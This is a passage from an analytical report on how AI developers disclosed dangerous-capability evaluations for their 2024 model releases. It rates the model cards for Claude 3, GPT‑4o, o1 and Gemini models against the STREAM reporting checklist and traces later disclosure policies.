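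But Sonnet 5 outperformed both Opus models in the comparison on one of the two CB-2 tests, though not in every condition. In that test, a model predicts which modified virus shells will assemble correctly. Mythos 5 would again be the safer comparison, since Sonnet 5 trailed it on this test. Sonnet 5's biological skills may be "comparable" overall, but the argument holds only if the smaller model is no better at any relevant skill.

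Anthropic's conclusion about AI research also assumes that it judged Mythos 5 correctly. It cleared that model because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of capability progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. If that judgment was wrong, Sonnet 5's lower scores would show only that it was less capable than a model already over the threshold.

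## The three developers compared, and measured against later reporting standards

To check a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, a reader needs the method, the result and the decision rule. In 2024 no developer published all three in full for any release. OpenAI published the most results, and Anthropic's decision rule for Claude 3 was the clearest published.

The table below compares the main releases. A release gets "full" in a column if it meets the following condition:

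- Method: the developer explains, for every area it tested, what the model or the volunteers had to do and how it scored them.
- Result: the developer gives a score for every area it tested.
- Decision rule: the developer gives, for every area it tested, the result that would have triggered a review or changed the verdict.
- Elicitation: the developer gives the model version, its handling of refusals, the tools and the number of attempts behind every published score.
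- Outside findings: readers can see the main findings of each evaluator that the developer named, at least one of them in the evaluator's own report.

"Partial" means the developer met the condition only in some areas, or gave an outline without the details. "Absent" means it published nothing a reader could use. A verdict alone also counts as absent. The first four marks cover only the model's own card or addendum, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

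| Release (2024) | Method | Result | Decision rule | Elicitation | Outside findings | When the evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Hacking scores in *Gemma 2* that summer |
| Claude 3, 4 March | Full | Partial | Full | Partial | Absent | Card with the release; separate report in May |
| GPT‑4o, 13 May | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | METR's report 86 days after release, card 87 days after |
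| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Addendum with the release; METR's report 132 days after |
| o1-preview, 12 September | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Card and METR's report with the release |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Addendum with the release; government institutes' report 28 days after |
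| o1, 5 December | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Card with the release; government institutes' report 13 days after |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 December | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nothing in 2024 |

Some of these marks are debatable. Claude 3 gets "full" for its decision rule because Anthropic gave a number in all three areas, although the biological threshold is ambiguous and experts could overrule the hacking score. Its "partial" for results might be higher if the marks also covered Anthropic's separate evaluations report, which Anthropic cited in June as its account of the full round of tests. But that report is dated May, and customers had been using the model since March.

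The June addendum gets "absent" for elicitation because, although Anthropic described how it dealt with refusals, it published no result that the description applied to. Anthropic did publish a score on a coding test similar to the one it used for autonomy, but that doesn't count as a result because the test wasn't the same.

OpenAI's "partial" marks for decision rules are generous. Those for GPT‑4o are based on the statement that OpenAI had preregistered thresholds for persuasion, and those for the o1 models are based on a figure for superhuman persuasion.

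The Gemini 1.5 Pro row is generous to Google too, because it includes scores from a report on a different family of models. The row may also look harsh beside the Gemini 1.5 report's high rating in *Audit Cards*, because that rating was for describing the testing, not for supporting a conclusion about a threshold.

### When the evidence appeared

OpenAI released the text version of GPT‑4o on 13 May, but the model's card is dated 8 August, so people used the model for 87 days without seeing the tests behind its rating.

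The card's focus on the model's voice features, which were still in a limited trial, partly explains the delay. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, and the last group tried the voice mode in the iPhone app. OpenAI could not have finished the voice section in May. But most of the dangerous-capability tests concerned text, and OpenAI could have published those results when it released the text model.

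Press reports in 2024 described OpenAI's tests of GPT‑4o as rushed, and reports of shortened testing followed in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) states that some past releases left only hours or days to consider the results, citing press accounts from both years. OpenAI wrote in the card that it tested GPT‑4o throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch".

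Both accounts could be true, because a final sweep can be short. OpenAI didn't give the sweep's dates or length, and "launch" could mean the text release in May or the later voice release. If it means the text release, OpenAI had the main results in May and withheld them for 12 weeks. If it means the voice release, the sweep is little evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested the text model before releasing it.

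Google's delays are harder to measure because it spread its evidence over several documents. It released the first Gemini models in December 2023, and its safety team tested them in January and published the results in March. Customers had the models for about three months before they could read the detailed evidence. Google published a technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro when it announced the model in February, but the table comparing that model's hacking scores with Gemini 1.0 Ultra's appeared in *Gemma 2* that summer.

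Anthropic was the most punctual of the three, but its two timely addenda contained no dangerous-capability scores. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1 with detailed cards in the autumn, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to choose between publishing quickly and publishing in detail.

### The version of o1 that OpenAI tested

The published evidence mostly supports thezvi's complaint that OpenAI largely did not test the version of o1 it released. OpenAI ran its hacking tests on a near-final version, METR had an earlier checkpoint, and the deception figure in the model card came from o1-preview.

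Testing an earlier version is normal when development continues until shortly before release, but the developer then has to show that the remaining changes made little difference. OpenAI wrote that the released o1's scores might differ slightly from those of the version tested. Three months earlier, however, the final o1-preview had done much better than the near-final version on software problems. OpenAI had no comparable measurement for o1 to support the word "slightly".

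Safety training also complicates the comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests in the o1 card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, even though it refuses more. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities. Anthropic had the same worry about its version of Claude 3 Opus without safeguards. Developers should therefore test both versions, since either could score higher.

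### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its authors, who include researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They developed it from the checklist Righetti used to criticise OpenAI's tests of o1-preview.

The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a model report earns one point for all or most of the required information, half a point for a set minimum, and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all the criteria.

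The first group concerns the threat and requires the developer to explain which attacker and kind of misuse the test covers, what a score would mean, and what a typical question looks like. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because novices score 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed.

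The second group covers how the developer built and marked the test. If people marked written answers, the report should describe their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the marking, the report should identify it and state whether anyone checked its marks against experts' marks. Automatic markers can be biased, for example towards answers from models of the same family.

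The third group is about elicitation, and the fourth is about the score. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, but a model that gives one dangerous answer in several runs may be more worrying than its average suggests.

Under the fifth group, developers should report a human comparison, including how much time people had and what motivated them. A baseline from hurried or bored experts is too low and makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human comparison has to explain why and offer another reference point, such as an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with their predecessors can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

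The sixth group covers how the developer interprets its results. The developer has to report its conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, how long staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreement. Another invented example shows how several tests can inform one decision. In it, the developer would raise the risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. Two of these were that the model beat the average expert on at least two benchmarks and that it raised novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer had given the conditions to the British and American institutes before it ran the tests.

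Developers can earn full marks without publishing hazardous or proprietary details. They can instead share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. This makes security a much weaker reason for omitting information.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it honestly. It also counts only what is in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that a benchmark's designers published elsewhere unless the report repeats them.

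### STREAM applied to Claude 3 and GPT‑4o

The marks below are this report's own application of the standard; McCaslin and colleagues did not assign them. Because the standard did not exist in 2024, the marks show how far the cards fell short of later expectations, not whether the companies broke a rule.

STREAM's first version covers benchmarks but not uplift trials, so the example uses one biological question set from each card. The Claude 3 set is the new multiple-choice one on which Opus beat Claude 2.1, and the GPT‑4o set tests tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The criteria in the sixth group apply to the whole biology section.

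| Criterion | Minimum, then what full credit adds | Claude 3 | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.i Threat | Ability tested, type of attacker and kind of misuse; then why the test suits them, and its limits | 0 | 0 |
| 1.ii Meaning of a score | Whether a score is strong evidence either way; then the exact scores, the reasons for them and when the developer set them | ½ | 0 |
| 1.iii Example | One question and answer; then whether they are typical | 0 | 0 |
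| 2.i Size | Number of questions; then how the developer chose any subset | 0 | 0 |
| 2.ii Format | Type of answer; then scoring details and changes to the original test | ½ | 0 |
| 2.iii Answer key | Who wrote it; then how anyone checked it | 0 | 0 |
| 2.iv and 2.v Marking of written answers (six criteria) | Who or what marked them, how, and with how much agreement | Not applicable | Not applicable |
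| 3.i Version | Which version, and whether it matches the released one; then any difference in ability | ½ | 0 |
| 3.ii Safeguards | Which were active, and any attempts to get past them; then how thorough those attempts were | ½ | 0 |
| 3.iii Elicitation | Prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold; then details such as examples and computing limits | 0 | 0 |
| 4.i Score | The most suitable statistic; then clear labelling and the reason for choosing it | 0 | ½ |
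| 4.ii Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar; then the number of runs | 0 | 0 |
| 4.iii Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there were none; then figures or a reason | 0 | 0 |
| 5.i Human comparison (three criteria) | Who took part, how they scored and under what conditions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 5.ii-a No human comparison | The reason; then supporting details | 0 | 0 |
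| 5.ii-b Other comparison | Another way to interpret the score; then why it is valid, and its uncertainties | ½ | 0 |
| 6.i Conclusion | The risk judgment and its consequences; then how much each piece of evidence counted | 1 | ½ |
| 6.ii What would change it | The results that would have altered the conclusion; then whether the developer registered them in advance | ½ | 0 |
| 6.iii Forecast | Likely gains from better elicitation over three to six months; then reasons, and when a model may reach a threshold | ½ | 0 |
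| 6.iv Time to interpret | A statement of how long staff had; then a rough figure | 0 | 0 |
| 6.v Doubts | Whether notable doubts or disagreements arose; then what they were and how the developer handled them | ½ | 0 |

Of the 19 criteria that apply, Claude 3 meets at least the minimum on nine and earns 5 points, while GPT‑4o meets it on two and earns 1. Half of Claude 3's points are for interpretation, because Anthropic explained what would trigger a review, admitted that the tests were experimental and suspected that it had not drawn out the model's full ability. Claude 3 earns nothing in the fourth group because Anthropic published no score for this question set, whereas GPT‑4o earns half a point there for its score of 69%.

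Several marks are debatable. Anthropic wrote that more work could improve elicitation and that its thresholds allowed for this, but it gave no time frame, so a strict marker would give no credit for the forecast. The marks for the comparison with Claude 2.1 and the meaning of a 25% jump are also borderline. Without credit for any of the three, Claude 3 would drop to 3.5 points. A lenient marker could raise GPT‑4o to 2 points, still below even that reduced score, by crediting the threat description from its uplift trial and assuming that Gryphon Scientific, which helped write the trial's questions, had also written this set.

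The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because its main biological evidence for GPT‑4o was the uplift trial, and STREAM's first version doesn't cover such trials. For these trials, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise disclosing how the researchers designed the task, why they chose their measurements and whether they consulted experts. OpenAI disclosed some of this for GPT‑4o, and more than Anthropic did for Claude 3.

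Some of the missing points would have been easy to earn. Neither card gives the number of questions in the set or an example question. OpenAI's January 2024 report on GPT‑4 had already included a biological question with sensitive parts removed, so the company knew how to do this safely.

### What later reports disclosed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers marked the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements. They then invited each company to object.

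Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met at the minimum level or better by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. No single report came close to that combined total. The table gives the number of applicable criteria on which each report met at least the minimum.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
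| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI's best 2025 result is far above GPT‑4o's two of 19. The tests and the markers differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's share hardly changed, from nine of 19 for Claude 3 to 11 of 23 for Opus 4. That could mean its reporting didn't improve, or that the marks for Claude 3 are too generous. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed over time.

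Reed and colleagues also found cases where missing details changed what a result appeared to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The results look much less reassuring in this comparison than in Google's, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes the comparison on that test less exact.

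In another case, the format of a test hid an improvement. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o1 and the newer o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed the verdict. Opus 4's report gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they combined into a decision. Claude 3's card was clearer about this, because crossing either of two biological thresholds would have triggered a review. Anthropic's reporting on how test results led to decisions therefore became less informative as it added tests.

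Companies have a reason to avoid rigid rules, since they may commit to a test that later turns out to be flawed. Reed and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer publishes indicative results that would suggest a higher risk, but remains free to change its mind. Readers could then see when the developer departed from its original plan and ask why. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so it would only have to publish them.

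In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which compares companies' safety practices, assessed seven developers and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial, the one for Claude Opus 4. In that trial, volunteers hired through two outside firms had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed "None" for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had run such a trial for GPT‑4o, so its entry presumably covers only more recent models. If so, OpenAI had stopped publishing the kind of evidence that was most informative in its 2024 biology section.

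### What developers have to show now

Anthropic's rules changed the most after 2024. The July 2026 edition of its policy requires Risk Reports, which must explain how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk, and argue whether the benefits justify it. Such a report would have addressed a major weakness of the 2024 cards, in which Anthropic often gave a verdict with little of the reasoning behind it.

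In the new policy, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In March 2024 it had published numerical cutoffs for all three areas it tested. It now relies on a written argument, which can include more kinds of evidence but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account.

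Some of the thresholds are more precise than before. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, reaches twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work. Outsiders can understand this definition, but they need Anthropic's internal data to check whether a model meets it.

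Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. In 2024 it named METR and the British institute in an addendum but didn't give their findings, so a published review would fill a gap. But Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the reports, including its training methods and the organisations it works with, so some of the missing information about elicitation could remain unpublished.

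Risk Reports would not replace model cards. A Risk Report describes the company's models at the time of publication, and a new model doesn't require another report unless it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. For an upgrade like the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, readers would still depend on what Anthropic chose to put in the model card.

Google now publishes separate framework reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, organised around its Critical Capability Levels. This fixes the most basic problem with its 2024 evidence, which never matched a test result to a level. A report organised this way can still omit the score at which Google would have concluded that a model had reached a given level.

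All of these are company policies, which the companies can rewrite, but public rules now exist alongside them. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 has its own definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so a Risk Report is not a guide to what the law requires.

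Such rules would have closed the gaps of 2024 only if they covered every significant release, set a deadline no later than the release date, and required publication. If they left out some significant releases, models like GPT‑4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash could still come out with no card. A later deadline would allow another delay like the 87-day wait for GPT‑4o's card. And if only a regulator saw the reports, no one else could check the developers' conclusions.
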